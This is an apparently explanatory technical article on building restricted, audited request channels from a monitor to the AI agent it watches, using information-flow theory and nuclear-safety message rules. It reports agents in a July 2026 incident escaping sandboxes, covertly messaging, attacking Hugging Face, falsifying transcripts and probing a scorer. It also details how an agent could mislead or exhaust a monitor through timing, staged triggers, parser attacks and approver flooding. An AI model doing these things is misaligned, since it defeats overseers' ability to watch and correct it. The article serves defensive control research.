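# Narrow, audited request channels from a monitor to the AI system it watches

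## Why a monitor asks anything of the system it watches

An AI agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out tasks, such as writing software or buying goods online, in open-ended environments. People who run an agent can use a monitor to watch it. A monitor is software, often a language model, that reads records of what the agent does and judges whether something has gone wrong. In the simplest arrangement, the monitor receives records and sends nothing back to the agent. A request channel adds a restricted path in the other direction, so that the monitor can ask for a missing record or for more detail about one that looks odd. Whether a monitor should have such a channel is debatable, because it may also give the agent new ways to influence the monitor.

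The monitored system includes the language model, the tools it can call and the software that runs them. The records this system produces are its telemetry. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), which deals with groups of agents that might conspire, recommends logging timestamped messages between agents, actions such as calls to outside services, and memory reads and writes. Its reason is that "Monitoring is only as strong as the logs it can see."

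Some program has to gather those logs. The collector is ordinary, non-AI software that runs on the same host as the agent, gathers the records and, where a request channel exists, carries out the requests. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a working example. A controlling program starts an isolated environment for each task. Inside it, a smaller program sets up the agent, runs it and gathers the files that the run produces, and the controlling program then copies those files out. A collector in this position can see processes and files that no outside observer could, but it also sits within reach of an agent that breaks out of its permissions. Cryptography does not remove that weakness. He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, propose a format in which the sending software signs every batch of records, and they still place a compromised sending host outside what the signatures can guarantee.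 (They use the word "collector" for the software at the receiving end.)

### One-way links

A one-way link lets data travel in only one direction, in this case from the monitored system to the monitor. A firewall can approximate one in software, but *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) points out that an attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall can rewrite its rules. A data diode enforces the direction in hardware. *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a device "that allows data to travel only in one direction."

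*Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), on the control systems of electricity networks, describes the usual construction, a one-way fibre-optic link in which the builder removes the transmitter from one side and the matching receiver from the other. No light source remains to send a signal backwards, so the guarantee depends on physics rather than digital logic. Story and den Besten built one from about $70 of parts, whereas some commercial products cost more than $100,000. They joined two fibre converters with a splitter. The sending converter will not start unless it detects a signal on its own receive port, so one branch of the splitter loops the sender's light back to it. The other branch runs to the receiver, whose transmit port they covered with electrical tape.

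Most network software expects replies, so it does not work over a one-way link without help. *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes* (Jones and Bowersox, 2006), which presents a diode designed for voting systems, describes these devices as working "without even a reverse channel for acknowledgment." Jones and Bowersox rejected USB and Ethernet ports because both need to exchange low-level signals even when the user's data flows only one way. Commercial products deal with this in software. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry describes hardware that physically cannot send anything back, with programs on either side that copy databases and imitate the servers other software expects to find. When a collector receives an acknowledgement in such a set-up, it comes from a program on its own side of the link and does not show that the monitor received anything.

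The direction of the link decides what it protects. MITRE's *Directional Network Link*, an entry in a public catalogue of computer defences, describes the standard industrial use, in which engineers can view data from a safety system but nobody can use the link to modify that system. If the link runs from an agent's host to its monitor, the monitor's findings cannot leak back along it, and an intruder who took over the monitor could not use the link to reach the host. But the link does not protect the monitor from the content of the records, since it also passes log lines written to mislead the monitor.

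### The case for never asking

In *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), Qinghua Lu, a researcher at the Australian science agency CSIRO, argues that the monitor should not query the agent at all. Lu is writing about tests of AI systems before release, in which evaluators may relax some safeguards to see behaviour that those safeguards would otherwise suppress. Lu proposes four design patterns for running such tests safely, including silent monitoring.

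In this pattern, the monitor uses a one-way channel to collect records of actions, tool calls and network activity, along with observations of the environment. It does not question the agent, change the agent's inputs or rewards, or write findings where the agent could read them. It sends its findings by a separate route to a human evaluator and to protected storage. Neither the agents under test nor any agents that help run it can interfere with the monitor or its records.

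Lu's main reason for keeping the monitor silent is that a capable agent may detect that it is being watched and change its behaviour or hide what it can do. Any feedback from the monitor gives the agent more evidence that it is being watched. Silence also lets evaluators see how an episode develops. If an agent escapes an inner sandbox (a closed-off environment for running untrusted software) but remains inside a controlled outer one, the evaluators may want to see whether it looks for another way out or recruits another agent. A visible reaction from the monitor would spoil that observation.

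Lu acknowledges the drawbacks. Because findings never reach the agent, they cannot correct what it is doing. Recording more detail on risky runs takes more computing power, storage and evaluator time. The agent may still work out that someone is watching, so the surrounding controls have to hold even if it starts to evade the monitor. Under Lu's hard stopping rule, activity must end if it could affect real systems or people outside the test, exceeds the agreed limits of the test, or "can no longer be monitored adequately."

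This argument counts only partly against a request channel. Lu prohibits querying *the agent*, whereas a request to the collector goes to a different program and puts nothing into the model's input. Lu's own architecture also actively inspects the test environment. Another of the four patterns, the independent verifier, runs additional tests where needed and checks, for instance, whether programs that should have stopped are still running. So Lu does not object to every inspection of the host. Still, an agent that can run commands on the host might notice the collector reading an unusual file or suddenly writing longer logs, and infer that the monitor had made a request. A request to the collector reveals less than a question to the model, but it stays hidden only if the host keeps the collector and the agent well separated.

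### What a silent monitor gives up

With a one-way link, the monitor cannot ask for a missing record to be sent again. Story and den Besten measured how often this matters on the link itself. They sent one gigabit of random data through their diode 10,000 times with netcat, a standard tool that has no protection against loss, and 93.89% of the transfers arrived intact. The failures occurred because the receiving program emptied its buffer too slowly. When their own program sent every block of data twice, no transfer failed, although at full speed each one took about twice as long. Loss on the link is therefore a weak reason to want a request channel, and longer interruptions are a better one. By default, their program can recover from the loss of up to 100 packets in a row, but not from the receiving machine being down for ten minutes. The missing records may still be on the agent's host,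 but the monitor cannot request them. He and Yu's design does recover from such interruptions, because the sending software keeps each batch until the other side acknowledges it, but a one-way link cannot carry acknowledgements.

A silent monitor also cannot look more closely at something suspicious. Someone has to decide before the run how much detail the collector will send, and may decide wrongly. In He and Yu's design, bulky diagnostic text stays in temporary storage on the host and is sent only when a preset condition occurs. That is sensible engineering, but a monitor whose suspicion matches no preset condition never sees the text. The alternative is to send everything all the time. He and Yu put the typical price of taking logs into a cloud service at $0.10 to $0.50 per gigabyte, and they cite studies in which 80% to 90% of the volume is unchanging boilerplate. A monitor then has to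 read it all, and Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that more capable AI monitors cost more to run and cheaper ones may catch less. This argument for asking is weak for one short, high-risk test, where full recording may well be affordable, but stronger for thousands of agents in daily use.

The third problem is that an absence of errors is ambiguous. As He and Yu observe, someone reading conventional logs cannot tell whether it means that everything is healthy, that part of the system has no instrumentation or that the network dropped the records. Sequence numbers help, since a jump from record 50 to record 60 reveals a gap, but the receiver cannot see the gap until record 60 arrives. Story and den Besten had a receiving program sit idle for hours after it apparently missed the opening message of a transfer. It exited only when they ran the sending program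 again by hand.

A one-way link can carry a regular "still running" signal from the collector, which reduces the ambiguity. If the signal stops, something has failed, but the fault could lie with the collector, the link or the monitor's own receiving software. Even a continuing signal may come from a timer in a program that has otherwise stopped working. An answer to a fresh request is better evidence that the collector is working, because the collector has to receive the request and act on it at that moment.

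These three losses matter more because of Lu's stopping rule. If activity has to stop when monitoring is no longer adequate, then at every unexplained gap operators must either end the run or hope that the gap is harmless. Official guidance adds similar pressure. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, and for a check that monitors and logging work before anyone restarts the agents. A request channel provides a less disruptive step to try before a shutdown. The monitor can ask for the missing records, and the run can continue if they arrive and fit with the rest.

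A request can clear up an innocent failure, such as a crashed process or a full disk. But if the agent has taken control of the collector, the answer may be as false as the telemetry, and a convincing false answer could prolong a run that should have ended.

### A coding agent and five requests

A simple case shows what such a channel might carry. A company gives a coding agent the task of repairing a program that fails one of its automated tests. The agent can read and edit files and run commands on its host. The collector on that host sends telemetry to a monitor elsewhere, and the monitor may make five kinds of request:

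- **Re-send a log segment.** The monitor has received record 4,200 and then record 4,260, and it asks for the ones in between.
- **Hash a listed file.** A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. An agent can make a failing test pass by rewriting the test instead of repairing the program. The monitor can ask for the hash of the test file and compare it with the original, and the file itself never has to travel. The company decides before the run which files are on the list.
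- **List processes.** The logs show the agent starting a background program but never closing it, so the monitor asks which programs are running now.
- **Raise the logging level.** The monitor asks the collector to record in more detail, for instance to include the full output of each command rather than its first line.
- **Confirm that it is alive.** Nothing has arrived for some minutes, and the monitor asks the collector for a sign that it is working.

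In each case the collector carries out the request and sends the answer. The model does not receive the request or help write the reply, although the reply may include text that the agent wrote, such as log entries or process names.

All five are requests for information. Raising the logging level comes closest to a command because it changes a setting on the host, but that setting affects only what the collector records, not the agent's permissions. The monitor cannot use the channel to pause or advise the agent, delete a file, or withdraw a password.

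Stopping the agent uses a separate path. Chan and colleagues make a similar separation in what they call an oversight layer, which has a monitoring system to detect when someone should step in and an interface through which a person or a trusted program does so. Lu also gives shutdown its own controller, which has to cancel running and pending tasks, including work that the agent delegated to others, disable schedules and revoke access. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* includes mechanisms to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity in its summary of the three agencies' practices. If shutdown powers ran through the request channel, anyone who could forge a request, or mislead the monitor into sending one, could use them against the host. Shutdown would also depend on the collector, which may have stopped responding when someone needs to stop the agent.

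## How a monitored system could influence its monitor through the channel

A monitored system already influences its monitor through its telemetry, so the question for a request channel is how much influence it adds. An incident from July 2026 shows how much agents can do with records alone. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

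METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some agents falsified their own transcripts. METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. An agent would break out of its container, a kind of sandbox, and replace part of the software that carries out tool calls. The transcript could then show one command while the host ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear signs of such substitution in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out larger, better-hidden ones. It also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

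A monitor that read these transcripts over a one-way link, with no request channel, would have received the false entries too. Malformed data, misleading text and meaningful silences can also reach a monitor without the channel, and an agent can still swamp a person with false alarms. The channel makes these problems somewhat worse. It also creates two new ones, because the agent's behaviour can cause the monitor to do something on the host, whereas with telemetry alone the agent gets no reaction. The agent can provoke requests, and it can learn from them if it can observe what the monitor does.

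### Malformed answers and misleading text

A parser is the part of a program that turns incoming data into a structure the program can use. If it handles unexpected input badly, whoever wrote the input may be able to crash the program or take it over. Suppose the monitor requests a list of processes from the coding agent's host. The agent chose the names of the programs it started, so it wrote part of the answer. A very long name could trigger a fault in the monitor's parser if the parser was built for short ones.

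The agents in the July incident attacked Hugging Face in a similar way. One of them uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's server return unrelated data in response to queries. Hundreds of others then began uploading their own malicious datasets, and later that day one agent ran its own code on the company's servers.

Ordinary telemetry also exposes a parser to attack, since the same process names appear in routine logs. The channel adds more formats to parse, and the code for rare answers probably gets less testing than the code for everyday records. The channel also makes a successful attack more valuable, because a hijacked monitor could use its requests to send information to the host, such as what it had learned about other agents.

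A valid record can also influence the monitor. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) notes that a language model that reads untrusted content may follow instructions hidden in it. When the monitor requests the records missing between 4,200 and 4,260, the answer may include comments that the agent wrote while editing code. Re-sending those comments adds little risk, because the monitor would have received them anyway if no records had gone missing. Raising the logging level adds more, because the monitor then reads each command's full output, including any text that the agent put there.

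Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's statement that an action has approval does not show that anyone approved it. Likewise, an agent's report in the log that it restored the test file is weaker evidence than a hash that the collector computed from the file.

### Delay and silence

The time an answer takes can also convey information. For example, the monitor might ask for the hash of the test file while the agent is running something heavy on the same processor, so the answer takes nine seconds instead of one. If the monitor treats slow answers as a sign of trouble and asks for a process list next, the agent has influenced it without changing the answer's text.

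The agent could even encode a message in its delays, with a short wait for 0 and a long one for 1. This would require a recipient, such as a monitor that runs the same model as the agent and has some tendency to cooperate with it. The July incident shows that agents can find unplanned ways to send messages when they have a recipient. The agents in that incident wrote to each other by creating directories in the cache of a service that OpenAI provided for installing software packages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

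Whether a program outputs something or stays silent can also convey information. In *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong describe a small program that reads a secret number, loops forever if the number is 0, and otherwise outputs 1. Although 1 is the only possible output, seeing it reveals that the secret was not 0.

An agent may also be able to slow or stop ordinary telemetry. A request makes the delay easier to read because it gives the agent and the monitor a shared point to measure from.

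Proofs of security can miss leaks through timing. Dongol analyses an email assistant that may send only a reply whose exact wording the user has approved. A hostile email contains an instruction to send private data instead, and the software around the assistant blocks that message unless the data happens to match the approved reply. The attacker receives the same single message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the two match. Dongol therefore finds the assistant secure against an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, but not against one who can time them. O'Neill and colleagues assume that users cannot see when events happen, so a proof under their definition does not cover delays unless the model includes a clock.

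### Staging behaviour to provoke requests

An agent can behave suspiciously on purpose. The coding agent might repeatedly save the test file without changing it, and the monitor might ask for a hash each time and find nothing wrong. If the monitor is limited to twenty requests an hour, the agent can use them up this way and then edit the file. Without a limit, the false alarms may waste the monitor's computing time or lead its operators to switch the trigger off.

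The agent may also want a side effect of the request. A higher logging level fills the disk faster, and a full disk can stop the collector from recording anything. Some agents in the July incident similarly tried to trigger resets of their own containers, which would have erased recent activity from their transcripts. METR saw no evidence that they had succeeded by July 13.

### Learning what the monitor suspects

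An agent that can see which files the collector reads could edit them one at a time and note which edits lead to a request. A monitor that sent no requests would not give the agent this feedback.

The July incident suggests that agents may work hard to get this sort of knowledge. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work, rather than by stealing answers. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But from reading the paper on ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they tried to learn more about the scorer. Some set up what METR calls trip-wires, which sent information back to the group after an agent had submitted its task and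 stopped running. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own task, to tell the rest what happened.

In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering transcripts always aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than people. A scorer differs somewhat from a monitor, and an agent that pursues a high grade has no obvious reason to study a monitor that does not affect the grade. The agents also expected a check that OpenAI had not implemented, so keeping quiet about a check does not stop agents from trying to get around it. But requests could make matters worse by correcting an agent's wrong guess, because an agent with an accurate picture of the monitor is harder to catch.

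### Flooding the person who approves requests

In some designs, a person must approve each request. Suppose the approver needs two minutes per request and so can handle thirty an hour. If the coding agent provokes sixty an hour by opening and closing sensitive files, the queue grows by thirty every hour. After four hours it holds 120 requests, and a genuine request added then will wait another four hours. The approver may also start to approve requests without reading them.

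An agent could flood a human reviewer with findings through its telemetry alone, because even a monitor that never sends the agent requests reports its findings to someone. Requiring approval for requests also delays the monitor's own investigation, which has to wait in the reviewer's queue.

An approval can also be used up before the action it was meant for. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the approval covers the next message whatever it contains. A hostile email gets the assistant to send private data first, so the software treats the approval as used and blocks the user's own reply. Similarly, if a person approved "the next hash request" instead of a hash of one particular file, an agent could use up the approval by provoking a request about a harmless file.

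### Requests that do not depend on the agent

Computer security has a formal way to state that one part of a system has no influence on another. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it, under the name noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it as a comparison between two histories. Let α be the sequence of actions that all parties performed, and let purge(α) be the same sequence without the actions of the party that should have no influence. In simplified form, the system is secure if an observer gets the same output after either one:

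output(α) = output(purge(α))

For a request channel, the party that should have no influence is the monitored system, and the output is the list of requests. Write x for everything the monitored system chooses, including its timing. Write z for everything else that affects the monitor, such as its schedule, its random numbers and its operator's settings. If R(x, z) is the resulting list of requests, with the time of each, noninterference requires:

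R(x, z) = R(x′, z) for all x, x′ and z

The monitor may still read the telemetry and report what it finds. Only its requests have to stay the same whatever the agent does.

Requests on a fixed schedule meet this condition, as do requests at random times if the agent cannot influence the random numbers. A triggered request is one that the monitor sends because of something it observed. It fails the condition if the agent could have behaved in a way that did not set off the trigger, because two choices x and x′ then lead to different lists of requests. A changed test file or an unclosed background program clearly depends on the agent. A gap in the records may come from a network fault or from the agent overloading the host, and the monitor cannot tell which from the gap alone.

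Some triggered requests satisfy strict noninterference because the agent does not control the trigger. For example, the monitor might request the records it missed after its own machine restarts, or an operator might request a process list after reading about a new software flaw. These requests are useful, but they cannot follow up a suspicion about the agent, because no request that responds to what the agent did can satisfy strict noninterference.

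The condition concerns what causes a request. A nightly hash request may always coincide with the agent's nightly test run because both follow the same clock, even though the agent did not cause the request. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean distinguishes the flow of information from the mere sharing of it, and calls the treatment of causes in definitions of information flow "very tricky."

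A noninterference condition between the agent and the requests also doesn't cover the answers. A request sent on a fixed schedule meets the condition, but the process list it returns can still contain a name that breaks the monitor's parser. The monitor may then no longer be running the program that its designers analysed.

### Letting influence through a declared function

Strict noninterference rules out many useful programs besides monitors. *Type-based Declassification for Free* (2019) gives the example of a password checker, which must reveal whether a guess was right, so its output depends on the password. The usual remedy is to specify exactly what the program may reveal. One policy in the same paper lets a program reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, and nothing else about it. Li and Zdancewic label a secret with the function through which it may become public, an approach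 that *Polymorphic Relaxed Noninterference* (2019) develops further. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (2012) calls the resulting condition noninterference modulo declassification.

Designers can limit influence in the same way. They declare a function f of the monitored system's behaviour, and the requests may depend on that behaviour only through f:

R(x, z) = g(f(x), z)

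Here g is the rule that turns the value of f into requests. Equivalently, if f(x) = f(x′), then R(x, z) = R(x′, z). Ferrando proves that the two forms are equivalent for the closely related question of when a monitor's observations are enough for it to give the right answer.

For the coding agent, f might be a yes-or-no value for whether anyone has saved the test file since the run began. The agent can still make the monitor request a hash by saving the file. But no comment, file name or explanation in the logs can change what the monitor requests.

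A narrow function can leave out information the monitor needs. If two histories give the same value of f but call for different requests, a rule that depends only on f cannot treat them differently. For example, a monitor whose requests depend only on whether someone saved the test file cannot ask about a strange background program. Ferrando also points out that filtering can distort how recent an event appears. If a rule requires an approval within the last six observations, and the filter discards some of the records since then, an old approval looks more recent than it is.

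Checking each request against a list of permitted ones is not enough to enforce the rule. *VERONICA* (2020) gives the example of a program that may release the day and month of someone's birth but not the year. Even if every value it releases is either the day or the month, the program can leak the year by using it to choose which of the two to release. Similarly, a monitor may be allowed to hash either of two files, but a comment in the agent's code could determine which one it picks.

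One way to enforce the rule is to send all influence through a component that computes f. Rushby studies this arrangement in an encryption device, where information may pass from the private side to the public network only through the encryption unit or a bypass for message headers. The definition with purge cannot express "only through." Rushby says that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to extend it was incorrect, and argues that a later theorem by Haigh and Young on the same problem is also wrong. Even a correct definition controls only the path, and Rushby notes that deciding what the component on that path should do is a separate problem. For a request channel, someone still has to choose a sensible f.

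### When the agent sees the request first

An agent that sees a request can choose its next move accordingly, so x need not be fixed in advance. *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems* (Wittbold and Johnson, 1990) shows why this matters with a short program, which O'Neill and colleagues reproduce. The program picks a random bit b and shows it to a user who knows a secret. The user replies with a bit y, and the program publishes 0 if b and y are equal and 1 if they differ. If the user had to choose y first, the published bit would be random and carry no information. But the user sees b first, and can publish a 0 by copying it or a 1 by sending the opposite.

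Random spot checks have the same weakness. Suppose the monitor picks one of fifty listed files at random and asks for its hash. If the agent couldn't change any of the files after the pick, tampering with any of them would risk detection. But an agent that sees the request in time can restore that one file before the collector reads it, an opportunity that telemetry alone doesn't give it.

O'Neill and colleagues therefore define security in terms of strategies, where a strategy is a rule for choosing the next input from everything seen so far. For a request channel, the requests would have to stay the same, or depend only on f, whatever strategy the monitored system follows. Clark and Hunt show in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that considering strategies is unnecessary for programs that always respond to the same inputs in the same way. This could include a monitor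 with fixed trigger rules, but not a language model that samples its output at random.

### Robust declassification and transparent endorsement

A triggered request reveals something about the monitor's private suspicions. Making secret information available in this way is called declassification. The request also lets untrusted records determine a trusted instruction to the collector. Treating information as more trustworthy than whatever influenced it is called endorsement. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) sets out conditions for declassifying and endorsing information safely.

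Robust declassification means that an attacker cannot influence what a program reveals. Cecchetti and colleagues test for it by comparing four runs, which combine two secrets, v₁ and v₂, with two attacks, w₁ and w₂. If T is what the attacker observes, the condition is roughly:

if T(v₁, w₁) = T(v₂, w₁), then T(v₁, w₂) = T(v₂, w₂)

So if one attack fails to distinguish the two secrets, every other attack must fail too. In the coding example, the secret might be what the monitor is watching for, and the attack is what the agent does:

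| | Monitor is watching the test file | Monitor is watching network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the test file alone | No request | No request |
| Agent edits the test file | Request for a hash | No request |

An agent can find out what the monitor is watching by editing the file, but learns nothing if it leaves the file alone, so the triggered request fails the test. Cecchetti and colleagues make an exception for "inept" attacks, which reveal less than the program's designers intended to release. That exception does not seem to help here, because the agent's choice decides whether the monitor sends a request at all. A scheduled hash request would pass because, although it might still reveal that the monitor is watching the test file, it would do so whatever the agent did.

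Transparent endorsement requires that a program endorse data only if the author of that data could have read it. For example, a password checker has to endorse an outsider's guess, meaning treat it as trustworthy enough to compare with the stored password. Without this rule, if faulty code passed in the stored password itself as the guess, the check would succeed even though the outsider never knew the password. Similarly, a bidder in a sealed auction could submit "the other bid plus one" without being able to see the other bid.

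A request channel could have the same flaw if it let an answer refer to a stored value instead of containing a hash. A host could then reply with a reference to the monitor's own copy of the correct hash, and the monitor would compare that copy with itself. Transparent endorsement forbids this. It does not stop an agent that computed the correct hash before editing the file and later took control of the collector, because that agent could read the value it submitted.

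Cecchetti and colleagues combine the two conditions into nonmalleable information flow. Endorsed data may influence what a program later reveals, but any two attacks that produce the same endorsed value must have the same effect. This requirement closely matches the rule about a declared function, with f(x) as the endorsed value.

One of their theorems also restricts the order of the steps, since data that is both secret and untrusted has to stay that way. If the monitor first mixes the agent's logs with its private suspicions, the result is both secret and untrusted, so it can never become a request. If it could, an attacker who can influence a secret may affect how much of it the program reveals, as *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) describes. The safe order is to compute f(x) from records the agent could have read, endorse that value, and only then combine it with anything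 secret.

Cecchetti and colleagues enforce these rules with a type system, which checks a program's code before it runs. Designers could apply such a check to ordinary software that computes f. But if the monitor is a language model that reads all the logs and decides for itself what to ask, the agent's influence and the monitor's secrets mix inside the model, where a type system cannot separate them.

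## Request formats with a fixed vocabulary

Designers can restrict which requests a monitor sends, even when the monitor is a language model. With a fixed vocabulary, people write a closed list of permitted requests before the run, and the monitor can only pick from that list. Misleading logs from the agent may cause the monitor to pick the wrong request or send it at the wrong time, but the monitor cannot send a request that isn't on the list.

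### From a code to a stored procedure

Each request on the list has a numeric code. Suppose code 2 means "hash a listed file" and the test file is number 7 on the list of files. When the monitor sees that the coding agent has saved the test file, it outputs 2 and 7, and ordinary software packs them into a message. The collector keeps a table that pairs each code with a stored procedure, a short program that people wrote and tested in advance. It looks up code 2, runs the hashing procedure on file 7 and returns the result. If the table has no entry for a code, the collector runs nothing and logs an error.

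Nothing in the message becomes part of a command. The monitor doesn't send the file's name. If it requested files by name, an agent could create a file whose name contains a command, and a poorly written collector might run that command, possibly with permissions the agent lacks. With a numbered list, the monitor can't refer to such a file.

The procedures also need care because the agent can change what they act on. It might replace file 7 with a named pipe, a special file that supplies no data until another program writes to it. A simple hashing procedure would then wait indefinitely. To avoid this, the procedure should accept only ordinary files and stop after a set time.

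### An example message

A complete request might have four fields:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4 bits | One of 16 values, each with a fixed meaning |
| Index | 8 bits | A position in a list that people fixed before the run |
| Sequence number | 32 bits | A count that rises by one with each message |
| Authentication tag | 128 bits | A check value that depends on a secret key |

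These add up to 172 bits, and four spare bits, which must be zero, bring the message to 22 bytes. The sequence number lets the collector detect when a request is missing, repeated or out of order. The sender computes the tag from the rest of the message and the key it shares with the collector. The collector can then repeat the calculation and reject the message if the tags differ.

For the coding agent, the codes could be:

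| Code | Meaning | Permitted index values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No request | 0 |
| 1 | Re-send a log segment | 0 to 255 |
| 2 | Hash a listed file | 0 to 49, for fifty files |
| 3 | List processes | 0 |
| 4 | Set the logging level | 0 to 2, for three levels |
| 5 | Confirm that the collector is alive | 0 |
| 6 to 15 | Unassigned | None |

Code 0 allows the monitor to send a message of the same length at every scheduled time, whether or not it wants anything.

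Code 1 has to refer to records that did not exist when people wrote the list. They can solve this by dividing the log in advance into segments of 60 records. The records missing between 4,200 and 4,260 then all fall in segment 70, which covers records 4,200 to 4,259. After 256 segments, or 15,360 records, the numbering starts again, and each index refers to the latest segment with that number.

The code and index together have 4,096 possible combinations, but this table permits only 312. The collector should reject the rest, including harmless-looking ones such as "list processes" with an index of 9. If the collector ignored the index for that code, the monitor could use those eight bits to send arbitrary data.

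### Why the last two fields should not be random

Many security protocols add a random number to each message so that an attacker cannot record a message and reuse it later. In a request channel, a random field would give a hijacked monitor somewhere to hide data. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this problem in the 1980s and named it the subliminal channel. If the monitor can choose a 128-bit random number, it can encrypt 16 characters of text and send the result instead. Well-encrypted data looks random, so an inspector without the key could not detect the substitution. The field would carry more than ten times as much data as the code and index together.

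The sequence number and the tag should therefore follow from fixed rules, so that the monitor cannot choose them. The collector should accept only one sequence number for each message. If it accepted any number higher than the last, the monitor could encode data in the size of the jumps. But if it required the last number plus one, it would reject every message after a lost one. Numbering messages by their scheduled times avoids both problems. If the channel carries one message a minute, the message in minute 500 has the number 500, whether or not number 499 arrived.

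The designers need a method that produces exactly one valid tag for each message and key. HMAC, a standard way to authenticate messages with a shared key, does this, but many digital signature schemes don't. In some, the signer picks a random number for each signature, so the same message can have many valid signatures. Newer schemes such as Ed25519 compute that number from the message and the private key, but a recipient who has only the public key cannot check that the signer did so.

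With HMAC, the collector must hold the secret key, so an agent that took over the collector could forge requests. This would gain the agent little, because it would already control the program that carries them out.

These rules help only if something enforces them before the message reaches the host. A hijacked monitor could put hidden data in place of the correct tag. The collector would reject the message, but the data would already be on the host, where the agent might read it. A safer design has the monitor supply only the code and index, while separate software, such as a broker, adds the other two fields.

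### Nuclear safety guidance on message formats

Engineers face a similar problem when a nuclear reactor's safety system exchanges data with less critical equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main guidance on this was DI&C-ISG-04. Its final revision, *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues* (2009), accepts two-way communication if restrictions ensure that it cannot harm the safety system.

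Several of the restrictions concern message format, which the designers have to settle in advance. "Every message should have the same message field structure and sequence", so a status value, for example, always sits in the same place. The sender includes every data item in every transmission, even if nothing has changed, so that the receiver behaves predictably. The receiver must detect any message it does not recognise and handle it by preset rules, and the safety logic must not use that message's contents. Incoming data goes to fixed memory locations that serve no other purpose.

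The guidance also puts communication and the safety function, such as deciding whether to shut down the reactor, on separate processors. The two share information only through a dedicated area of memory, where the safety processor has priority. The safety processor must be able to finish its work on time even if it cannot reach that memory. It does not exchange acknowledgements with outside equipment or accept interrupts from it.

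The strictest rule is that no outside message may affect the order in which the safety processor carries out its instructions. For instance, a message should not be able to make it run a subroutine (a self-contained piece of a program). Taken literally, this rule would exclude the collector described above, because code 2 makes the collector run the hashing procedure.

Designers could come closer to the rule by splitting the collector into two programs. One would gather telemetry in a fixed loop and never read requests, and the other would handle requests. In a stricter version, the first program would also hash all fifty files and list the processes every minute, leaving the results in shared memory. The second would only copy out the result the monitor requested. An agent watching the collector's file reads could no longer tell from them which file the monitor had asked about. But this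 version would use more computing power, and a result could be up to a minute old.

The NRC gives twelve examples of communication faults, and the example message deals with most of them. Sequence numbers reveal lost, repeated and reordered messages. The tag reveals corrupted messages, messages from an unknown sender and, if each host has its own key, messages sent to the wrong host. A fixed length prevents a message from overflowing the memory set aside for it, and the table of permitted values catches data outside the expected range. Late messages and floods of messages need separate limits.

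The NRC wrote this guidance with faults in mind more than attackers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Consensus Position on Data Communication Independence for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which regulators from 13 countries endorsed, contains similar principles but explicitly excludes cyber security. A format that prevents accidents may still let a sender deliberately hide data, so the example message also needs the rules about random fields.

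The agency also recommends sending data from more safety-critical systems to less critical ones and avoiding the reverse. If the monitor counts as the more critical system, requests go in the preferred direction and telemetry goes in the discouraged one. By this analogy, there is more reason to worry about the answers than about the requests. But the collector's job of keeping the telemetry coming is also essential, and the NRC's restrictions are a good guide to protecting it from requests.

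DI&C-ISG-04 is no longer in force as a separate document because the NRC incorporated it into Regulatory Guide 1.152, Revision 4, in July 2023, according to the agency's status page, *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*. That guide endorses, with some exceptions, a 2016 standard from the engineering association IEEE, which had adopted several of the criteria in DI&C-ISG-04, according to an NRC memo. The public draft of the guide, the NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), repeats the rule about subroutines almost word for word. Plant operators do not have to follow the guide, according to the NRC's notice of its publication, *Regulatory Guide* (2023).

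### Codes, bounded parameters and free text

The simplest request is a code with no parameters, such as "list processes". A bounded parameter adds a choice from a limited set, such as one of fifty files. A free-text parameter lets the monitor write part of the request in its own words.

Software for monitoring ordinary computers offers all three. Nagios is a widely used monitoring system, and its Nagios Remote Plugin Executor (NRPE) is a program that runs on each monitored machine and carries out checks when the Nagios server asks for them. This puts NRPE in much the same position as the collector. Nagios' *Configuring NRPE Commands To Accept Arguments*, the official documentation, shows three ways to set up a check on how many users are logged in:

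- **Static command.** The server sends only the name `check_users`. A file on the monitored machine contains the full command, including the numbers of users, 5 and 10, at which NRPE should report a warning or a critical problem.
- **Values only.** The file on the machine still fixes the program and its options, but the server sends the two numbers.
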